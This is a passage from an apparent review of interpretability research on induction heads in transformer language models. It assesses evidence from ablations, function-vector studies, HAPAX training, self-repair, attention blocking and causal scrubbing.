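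The fifth argument was that the mechanism known from small models should lower the loss at later tokens, since a longer text offers more matches to copy from. The mechanism could also extend to matching similar words instead of identical ones. The sixth argument was that the measurements looked much the same in small and large models, so a shared mechanism was the simplest explanation.

### The authors' grades and the five errors

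Olsson and colleagues graded each argument themselves. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning, with blanks where they gave none:

| Argument | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared timing | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
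| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | |
| Examples of abstract behaviour | | | Plausibility |
| Known mechanism | Weak, mechanistic | | |
| Similarity across sizes | | | Analogy |
| Best evidence overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence for the weaker claim, that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, as strong and causal in both groups of small models and medium in large ones. These ratings are fair, and more cautious than many later citations of the paper.

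Of the problems raised in the 2019 dispute, the study handled baselines best. It compared its training results with those of one-layer models and ablated other heads as well as induction heads. The researchers tested the importance of induction heads directly in small models, but in large models they had to infer it from attention patterns and timing, an inference the 2019 critics had warned against.

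"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines an induction head partly by what it writes, but its evidence on timing used only the prefix-matching score, and many later studies defined induction heads by prefix matching alone. Measuring the score on random tokens makes it less likely that the attended vector contains more than simple information about nearby tokens. The claim about in-context learning, however, concerns natural text, which lacks this safeguard. The most serious rival explanation, which the paper itself raises, is that other kinds of composition form at the same time. Its evidence could not exclude this in large models.

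### Heads that carry a task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, started from few-shot learning and looked for the heads that mattered. They gave the model GPT-J, which has 448 heads, examples of a task such as finding a word's opposite, and recorded each head's average output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples so that the task was no longer clear. Running the model on such a prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and calculated

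effect = P(right answer, with the replacement) − P(right answer, without it)

The ten heads with the largest average effects attended mainly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads might, but only three of them had high prefix-matching scores on repeated random tokens (0.31, 0.49 and 0.56). A researcher who ranked heads by induction score would therefore have missed most of the heads that mattered for these tasks and included some with little effect.

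The heads' output also differs from what their attention suggests. Todd and colleagues added up the ten heads' average outputs for a task to form a "function vector" and inserted it while GPT-J processed prompts that contained no examples. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent on questions that GPT-J could answer when given ten examples. With the vector for opposites, GPT-J completed "The word 'x', means" with the opposite of x 55 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent without the vector.

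The new prompts did not contain the earlier answers, so copying cannot explain this result. The heads attend to example answers but write information about the task, which later layers apply to a new word. In an attention heat map, these heads would appear to copy the answers.

### Removing one kind of head and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked every head by its induction score, which is based on its attention on repeated random tokens, and separately by Todd and colleagues' measure of a head's effect. In seven models, the top 2 percent of the two rankings had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5 to 15 percent. But the rankings were related, since in most models the top function-vector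 heads had higher induction scores than about 90 to 95 percent of all heads.

The overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads can mislead an ablation study. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest induction scores, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads, which agreed with earlier work by Crosbie and Shutova and others. They then repeated the test but kept any head in the top 2 percent for function vectors. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

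The tests used 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt, and the researchers removed between 1 and 20 percent of the heads. The result is good evidence that a high induction score alone does not make a head important for these tasks, but weaker evidence about induction as a process. If a head both copies and carries task information, the second test does not remove it, and nobody can tell from its two scores which function the model was using.

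The direct comparison between the two kinds of head is also biased towards function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt chose those heads for their effect on few-shot answers and the induction heads for where they attended, so we should expect the function-vector heads to matter more. They evaluated the ablations on tasks they had not used to choose the heads, which removes the most obvious bias, but the prompts still had the same general form. The comparison with random heads avoids the bias from choosing the two kinds of head differently and is more informative.

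The results changed when Yin and Steinhardt measured the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads, although the gap shrank as models grew. The two studies mostly measured different abilities, so Yin and Steinhardt's results contradict the central claim of Olsson and colleagues less than they seem to.

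In models below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head affected the fall in loss about as little as removing random heads. This partly conflicts with the causal evidence Olsson and colleagues reported in small models with MLPs. The results may differ because the ablations spared the overlapping heads, or because the models themselves were different.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed heads through the training of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector scores began rising around step 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads had high induction scores early on and lost them as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function. But induction appearing first does not show that it was necessary,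 so the next step was to train a model with less induction.

### Training a model with less reason to copy

Şahin and colleagues did this with a method they call HAPAX, after the term for a word that occurs only once in a text. During training, the model still reads the whole text, but the loss leaves out any token the model could have predicted by copying from an earlier matching pair. For example, if "Mr Dursley" has already occurred, the loss leaves out "Dursley" the next time it follows "Mr". This removed 31.7 percent of the tokens from the loss.

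Researchers trained an ordinary model and a HAPAX model, each with a billion parameters, on the same data. After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model could continue repeated random tokens 93.7 percent of the time and the HAPAX model 13.3 percent. A control model, for which the researchers left out as many tokens as for the HAPAX model but chose them at random, scored 93.5 percent. The HAPAX model's drop in copying therefore came from which tokens they left out.

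They then tested the models on 34 few-shot tasks that call for an answer from outside the text, with five examples in each prompt. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. A second version of the test kept the right answer out of the examples. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
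|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitalisation (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Classifying text and answering questions (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

Few-shot learning of this kind emerged at about the same time in both models and reached a similar level. Results were similar for a pair of models with 2.8 billion parameters, where the ordinary model scored 23.0 percent on the standard test and HAPAX scored 25.2 percent. This kind of learning therefore does not require many strong induction heads to form abruptly.

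The version with excluded answers probably overstates HAPAX's ability, because the training method not only removes a reason to copy but can also reward avoiding earlier answers. Suppose "Dursley" has followed "Mr" once. When "Mr" comes again, the next token counts towards the loss only if it is not "Dursley", so the model can lower its loss by making "Dursley" less likely. That habit helps when the right answer is never among the examples. On a sentiment task, excluding the answer lowered the ordinary model's score from 64.6 to 2.7 percent, apparently because that model repeated the labels it had seen, and raised HAPAX's score from 17.4 to 36.8 percent. The word-form and translation results are better evidence, since excluding the answer hardly changed either model's score.

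The same incentive helps explain how the heads differed between the two models. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8 at some point in training, compared with one in the HAPAX model. Şahin and colleagues took the ten highest-scoring heads in each model and, one head at a time, replaced the head's output with an average. In the HAPAX model, six of the ten had been suppressing the token that induction would predict. Training had changed the output of such heads but kept some of the attention pattern.

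Two of the top ten heads in the ordinary model also suppressed the right token. This number matters more in practice because researchers usually study models with ordinary training. It comes from ten heads in one model, but it agrees with what McDougall and colleagues found in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small.

The ordinary model showed the sudden improvement in the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues had described, but the HAPAX model got worse on this measure during training even as it learned tasks from examples. When Şahin and colleagues restricted the measure to tokens that a model could not predict by copying, the sudden improvement disappeared and the two models did not differ significantly. The shared timing that Olsson and colleagues observed is therefore good evidence that induction heads produce copying, but poor evidence that they produce few-shot learning.

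HAPAX did not eliminate copying, so some induction may still have helped with the tasks. By the end of training, its accuracy on repeated random tokens was 66 percent lower than the ordinary model's. A stricter version, which also left out near-matches such as the same word with and without a leading space, lowered accuracy by 89 percent. That model scored only 10.9 percent over all 34 tasks, but it named capital cities almost as well as the ordinary model (29.1 against 29.6 percent). Its other losses are hard to interpret because the stricter rule removed more than half of the training signal. Even if a model can learn tasks without strong induction heads, ordinary models may learn them differently.

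An earlier attempt by the same team shows that a low score can also mislead, by suggesting that a model cannot copy when it can. They penalised the prefix-matching pattern itself during training. The scores fell, but the models still learned to repeat random tokens, because their heads read the necessary information from a neighbouring position.

### Recalling words in order

High-scoring heads have done better in tests of ordered recall. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 common words in random order, then repeated one word from the middle of the list. They averaged the predictions over 5,000 orderings to cancel out associations between particular words. The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma gave the highest probability to the word that had followed the repeated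 word in the list.

Removing the 100 heads with the highest induction scores reduced this preference. The table gives the probability of the next word in the list.

| Instruction-tuned model | Top head removed | Top 100 heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.0430 | 0.0142 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0035 | 0.0016 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0042 | 0.0002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0007 | 0.0006 |

Removing 100 random heads from outside the 300 highest scorers raised the next word's probability in all four of these models. The contrast is good evidence that the high-scoring heads promote the next word, and it comes from models larger than most of those in earlier ablations. But the preference for that word was small before any heads were removed. Even Mistral gave it a probability of only about 4 percent, and Llama showed almost no preference for it.

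In the instruction-tuned models, the average induction score over all heads ranged from 0.26 to 0.50, which would mean that a typical head gave a quarter to a half of its attention to one token out of a thousand or more. That is hard to reconcile with the many heads in other models that attend mainly to the first token. In Llama, most scores were close together, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the "high-scoring" heads may not be a distinct group.

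Bajaj and colleagues also used a few-shot prompt that showed lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact repetition, and asked the model to repeat a new list. Llama and Qwen could do this, and removing high-scoring heads hurt their performance more than removing random heads did. Although the prompt is few-shot, it contains every answer, so the result supports a role for high-scoring heads in copying. It does not conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's results, which came largely from tasks that need new answers.

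### What a high score supports in a large model

A high prefix-matching score shows only where a head attends on repeated random tokens. A researcher also has to measure the head's output before calling it an induction head in Olsson and colleagues' sense. Even together, these measurements do not establish the mechanism.

A group of heads that passes both tests is a good candidate for explaining how a large model repeats text. Ablations with random controls have supported this often enough to make it a reasonable starting assumption, though not in every model. For few-shot learning, the induction score is at most a reason to run an experiment. The researcher would have to ablate the heads during the task, compare the drop in performance with the drop from ablating random heads, and check whether it comes from heads that also carry function vectors.

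The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models is still plausible if it refers to the fall in loss over the course of a text, because much of that fall comes from repetition. No one has shown what share of the fall induction heads produce in the largest models. If the claim refers to learning new tasks from examples, the ablations in models above a billion parameters count against it.

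## What causal interventions can and cannot verify

Most of the causal evidence about induction heads comes from ablations. An ablation can show that a model depends on a head, but it can't show that the head matters because of where it attends, let alone that an account of the whole circuit is right. Researchers test those claims with other interventions.

| Intervention | Claim it tests | Closest test in the 2019 dispute |
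|---|---|---|
| Remove the head's output | The model needs this head. | None, as the classifiers had no separate heads |
| Change the head's attention weights but not the vectors they multiply | It matters where the head attends. | Shuffled weights, adversarial weights and erasure |
| Replace the head's pattern with the one a hypothesis predicts | The hypothesis describes the pattern well enough. | None, as the adversarial search looked for a different pattern with the same output |
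| Replace everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from unrelated text | The whole account is right. | None |

Jain and Wallace altered attention weights without a hypothesis about what those weights did. Shuffling the weights tests whether an arbitrary change affects the model's output, and their adversarial search finds a change that has little effect. Circuit researchers predict which attention weights a head needs and then alter those weights, so a failed prediction is evidence against a specific account of what the head does.

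### Removing a head

Even a simple ablation is easy to get wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) reports an error in existing code for ablating heads in GPT-2 small. An attention layer in this model computes 64 numbers for each of its 12 heads, puts them side by side and multiplies all 768 by one matrix, which contains the W_O of every head. The code set 64 numbers to zero after this multiplication, when each number could already contain contributions from all 12 heads. To remove one head, a researcher has to zero its 64 numbers before the multiplication.

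Suppose there are only two heads, with outputs 3 and 1, and the matrix returns their sum and difference, 4 and 2. The correct way to remove the first head is to set its output to zero before applying the matrix, which gives 1 and −1. Setting the matrix's first output to zero instead gives 0 and 2, and that 2 still depends on the first head.

Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. The model saw four random words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.057, and their top five heads had none in common. Huang does not say how many published studies contain this bug. The faulty code still produces a ranking of heads, so the bug is hard to notice from the results and researchers have to test the code itself.

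The choice of performance measure can also hide the effect of removing a head. GPT-2 small got none of a set of simple additions right, so its accuracy on them could not fall. It got 99.5 percent of the copying problems right, but accuracy could miss an effect there too. The model's average log-probability for the right word was −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44 percent. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average. That would reduce 44 percent to about 29 percent, and the right word could still be the model's top choice.

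Huang selected these five heads on half of the copying problems and measured their effects on the other half, so lucky selection cannot explain the result. For controls, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and another 1,000 sets from the same layers as the chosen heads. Their average effects were 0.029 and 0.051 nats, and no set reached 0.412. These controls provide a much firmer baseline than the five random sets in Xu's closure test. But Huang averaged the effects of removing heads one at a time, so the experiment does not test whether heads compensate for one another.

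Whether the five heads matter for copying in particular is less clear. Removing them also lowered the log-probability of correct answers to addition problems, by about 0.27 nats. The difference between the two effects, 0.139 nats, was larger than for most random sets of heads (p = 0.078). Huang then ran a larger test, with 500 examples per task, after committing to report the result whatever it was. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, heads chosen the same way did have a clearly larger effect on copying than on addition. Addition is an imperfect comparison because GPT-2 small can't do it, so the log-probability may partly reflect how likely the model is to produce any number at all.

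The top five heads were 0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0. None of them is an induction head or a previous-token head in the circuit that Wang and colleagues described for the same model, although 0.10 is one of their duplicate-token heads. That circuit includes only heads that matter for one type of sentence, so it may omit other induction heads. But three of the five are in the first layer, so they can't be induction heads of the usual kind. In a comment printed with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum reported that likely induction heads in GPT-2 mostly start around the middle layers.

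Ranking heads by the damage their ablation causes favours early heads, because everything after them depends on their output. Ablation without reading attention patterns therefore found heads that affect copying but missed the known induction heads. By contrast, when Wang removed the five heads with the highest induction scores from GPT-2 small together, the model lost most of its gain from repeated text. The tasks differ, but the contrast supports using attention patterns to decide which heads to test. Huang does not claim that the five heads compute induction, only that removing them has a larger effect than the controls.

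### Self-repair

An ablation can also underestimate a component's importance, because later parts of the model may compensate for its loss, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured this compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a person plays, by replacing the layer's output with its output from other prompts.

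The researchers compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they ablate the layer and let everything after it react. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation can also disrupt later layers.

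Ablating a layer could lower the answer's logit by less than the layer had contributed, for two reasons. A later attention layer often added more to the logit than it had before, which McGrath and colleagues called the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. When a middle layer was ablated, these two changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit, so ablating a layer that contributes 1.0 might lower the logit by only 0.3. The researchers therefore warned against treating a component as unimportant just because ablating it has little effect.

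Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for single heads on ordinary text, in models of several families and sizes. They defined it as

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3, which is the self-repair. On average, self-repair only partly offset the ablation, but it varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so researchers cannot correct ablation results with a fixed factor.

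Some of this repair involves no other head or neuron. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S, which is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller factor S′ and everything that remains counts for more. If no later component reacts, the change is

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

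Suppose a head adds 0.5 to a logit of 10, and ablating it changes the final LayerNorm scale from S to S′, with S/S′ = 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. An analyst might look for a backup head to explain the 0.19 difference, which came from dividing by a smaller LayerNorm scale. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this effect explains up to about 30 percent of self-repair, though they considered the figure a rough guide.

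They also remarked, without testing it systematically, that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to undergo self-repair, which would make ablations of these heads easier to trust. But their measure covers only what a head adds directly to the logits, and a previous-token head acts mainly through other heads. Wang's ablations in GPT-2 small suggest that other heads can largely replace previous-token head 4.11.

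More recent work suggests that part of the apparent repair occurs because a routine correction stops when there is nothing to correct. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write when a model runs normally. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The later layer also adjusted its correction to the strength of the earlier layer's output. Removing the earlier layer should therefore shrink the correction too, making the net loss smaller than the removed layer's own contribution. Patrawala and colleagues did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so ablation results from that much-studied model may not carry over to newer ones.

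### Activations the model never normally produces

An ablation can create a combination of activations that no text would produce, and the model's behavior may then be poor evidence of what the head does. For example, Olsson and colleagues noted that removing a head may shift an MLP neuron's input enough to stop the neuron from working properly, even if the head had no meaningful role in what the neuron does. This was one reason they trusted ablations more in attention-only models. In such a model, if the researcher keeps the attention patterns fixed, removing a head just subtracts every term that contains it from the logits.

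However, holding the attention patterns fixed makes a previous-token head look less important than it is, because whatever the head contributes to a later head's pattern survives the ablation. Elhage and colleagues' test had this problem.

Serrano and Smith had already addressed this problem in 2019. They rescaled the remaining weights after each erasure because the output would otherwise have shrunk towards zero in a way the model had never encountered in training. Setting a whole head to zero has a similar effect on the residual stream. In one head of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation reduced the factor S on every token they tested, compared with 98.75 percent of tokens for mean ablation and 90.66 percent for resample ablation. In a last-layer head, zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even when the head had been supporting that token.

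Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over many texts. This keeps whatever the head writes regardless of the text, so the test covers only the part that varies with the text. Resample ablation inserts the head's output from another text, so the replacement is a vector the head actually produces. The result depends on which text the researcher picks. McGrath and colleagues used 15 replacement prompts for each ablation because single replacements gave noisy results. With either method, the inserted output may still not fit the rest of the text. Rushing and Nanda recommended holding the normalization factor fixed or patching individual paths.

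Huang used only zero ablation and acknowledged this as a limitation. Zero ablation may help explain why first-layer heads appeared most important, since it removes any constant signal they supply, and every later layer has adapted to that signal during training. Mean ablation would keep the signal and show how much of the heads' apparent importance depends on it.

### Blocking only the induction pattern

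A researcher can test whether a head matters because of where it attends by leaving the head in place and blocking part of its attention pattern. Crosbie and Shutova did this with Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They ranked the heads by induction score and compared blocking the induction pattern in the top 3 percent with removing those heads by mean ablation. As a control, they removed random heads from the same layers.

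The models had to learn an arbitrary rule from examples. In one task, a fruit followed by an animal ("grape shark") had the label "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession ("couch soldier") had the label "Bar". The table gives accuracy in percent with 10 examples in the prompt, or 20 for the tasks with four labels. Guessing would give 50 percent with two labels and 25 percent with four.

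| Model and task | Intact | Pattern blocked | Heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, repeated letters | 91.3 | 58.7 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama, word pairs, two labels | 99.4 | 82.2 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Llama, word pairs, four labels | 78.3 | 45.2 | 40.8 | 71.4 |
| InternLM, repeated letters | 88.1 | 61.2 | 72.5 | 84.1 |
| InternLM, word pairs, two labels | 95.6 | 83.3 | 89.1 | 96.3 |
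| InternLM, word pairs, four labels | 77.3 | 37.4 | 41.3 | 73.1 |

In Llama, blocking the attention pattern caused most of the damage that removing the heads caused. This is good evidence that the heads matter because of what they read from the blocked positions, which removing the heads alone could not have shown.

In InternLM, blocking the pattern did more damage than removing the heads altogether. Crosbie and Shutova concluded that these heads depend on their usual pattern to work, but some of the extra damage may come from misleading information that the blocked heads add. They blocked a position by setting its score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight zero and scales up the others, as in Serrano and Smith's erasures. If a head had 0.9 of its attention on blocked positions and 0.1 elsewhere, it now puts all its attention elsewhere and writes ten times as much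 from there. Mean ablation instead replaces the head's output with a neutral average. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other positions in the same heads would help separate the two explanations.

The blocked pattern was also broader than strict induction. Crosbie and Shutova stopped each token from attending to anything that had directly followed a token of the same category. Each example ended with a colon and then its label, so the final colon could no longer attend to any earlier label, right or wrong. The result shows that these heads need access to the labels, but not that they find the right one by matching. Blocking the labels would also disable any function-vector heads in the group, since those attend mainly to the examples' answers.

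Crosbie and Shutova tested more natural tasks only by removing heads. When Llama had to recognise subjective sentences, removing the 1 percent of heads with the highest induction scores cut the benefit of having examples by 63.8 percent, compared with 11.8 percent for random heads. They acknowledged that induction scores were a proxy for the mechanism, and that disabling one process can't show whether others contribute to the same ability.

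### Replacing the pattern with an ideal one

Blocking shows that part of a pattern is necessary. To find out whether a description of the pattern is sufficient, a researcher can replace the real pattern with one built from the description. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported such a test in a comment printed with Olsson and colleagues' paper. The models were attention-only transformers with two layers, often with one previous-token head and one induction head. The measure was

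share recovered = (loss without the head − loss with the ideal pattern) / (loss without the head − original loss)

If ablating a head raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.20 and the ideal pattern lowers it to 3.07, the share recovered is 0.13 / 0.20, or 65 percent.

For the previous-token head, a pattern that always attends to the previous token recovered 99 percent of the head's contribution. The induction head was harder to describe. A simple description, in which the head attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current one and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65 percent. Adding matches on the last two tokens, so that the head attends to C in "A B C … A B", recovered another 10 percent. About a quarter of the head's contribution therefore depended on attention that the longer description missed.

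In 2019, Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights unlike the model's own, and an output that stayed the same under those weights counted against attention as an explanation. The Redwood test used weights meant to imitate the model's own, so a loss that stayed almost the same counted in favour of the hypothesised pattern. Both inferences can therefore be right. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to choosing weights separately for each text, but their objection doesn't apply to the Redwood test, which used a single rule for every text.

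Their uniform-weights baseline would still be a useful addition. The comment compares the ideal pattern with removing the head, but not with a deliberately wrong pattern. If uniform attention also recovered most of the loss, the 99 percent figure would be weak evidence for previous-token attention. This is less of a concern for the induction head, because changing the description changed the score.

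### Resampling everything the hypothesis leaves out

An ideal attention pattern can recover nearly all the loss even if the rest of the explanation is wrong, because every other part of the model still works normally. Redwood researchers developed a stricter method called causal scrubbing. They split the model's computation into paths, gave the real text to the paths that mattered under their hypothesis, and gave unrelated text to the others. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should hardly change.

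The researchers applied the method to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They identified two induction heads and a previous-token head from their attention patterns, so the patterns served as a source of hypotheses. They measured the loss only after tokens for which induction tends to be useful. Giving the induction heads unrelated text raised this loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The table shows the percentage of that increase each hypothesis recovered, first when the researchers tested the queries, keys and values separately and then together.

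| Hypothesis about what the induction heads use | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard circuit, with queries and values from the tokens themselves and keys from the previous-token head | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| All first-layer heads contribute, but only through their typical attention to the current and previous tokens | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
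| The previous-token head and three heads that attend to copies of the current token also keep their real attention | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens, and the three copy-attending heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
| The same, with a simple rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

The standard circuit recovered only 35 percent. Its keys alone recovered 79 percent and its values 90 percent, so the low score doesn't mean the circuit is an illusion. But the induction heads also used information from other first-layer heads and from tokens further back, and the previous-token head did not always attend to the previous token. In "I've", it skipped the apostrophe and attended from "ve" to "I". The team had asked some of the researchers behind the 2022 induction-heads paper to guess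 the score in advance, and their guesses were roughly right.

One of the extra heads, 0.2, shows how a pattern can mislead. On a text about American politics, it attended from "Democratic" to every earlier "Democratic", which looks like a search through the text. But in this model, first-layer values depend only on the token, not its position. Every copy of the word therefore supplies the same vector, and the head writes what it would have written if it had attended only to the current token. When the researchers treated the three heads of this type as attending only to the current token, the queries still recovered 97 percent. The two-position example from the 2019 dispute works the same way, since moving attention between equal values does not change the output.

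The 35 percent is consistent with Scherlis's 99 percent for the previous-token head. Scherlis changed one pattern and left the rest of the model intact, so other heads could still compensate for whatever the ideal pattern lacked. Causal scrubbing prevented this. A researcher who had run only the easier test could have believed that the standard circuit was almost complete.

A high score is not enough to verify a hypothesis either, because a vague hypothesis scores better than a precise one. A hypothesis that treats everything as relevant would recover 100 percent without explaining anything. The team therefore kept looking after reaching 91 percent and preferred more specific hypotheses that scored 86 and 89 percent. Another hypothesis might also reach the same score with different paths, much as several circuits fitted the small network that Méloux and colleagues studied.

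Interventions can still decide between mechanisms that someone has proposed. An induction head could find its target through keys supplied by a previous-token head or, in a variant that Olsson and colleagues reported in GPT-2, through its queries. Wang and colleagues tested both routes in GPT-2 small by patching the paths into the induction heads. Patching the paths into the keys identified previous-token heads 4.11 and 2.2 and made the model worse at naming the indirect object. Patching the paths into the queries had no significant effect. This favours the previous-token mechanism for these heads on these sentences, but the test could not have revealed a third mechanism that nobody had proposed.
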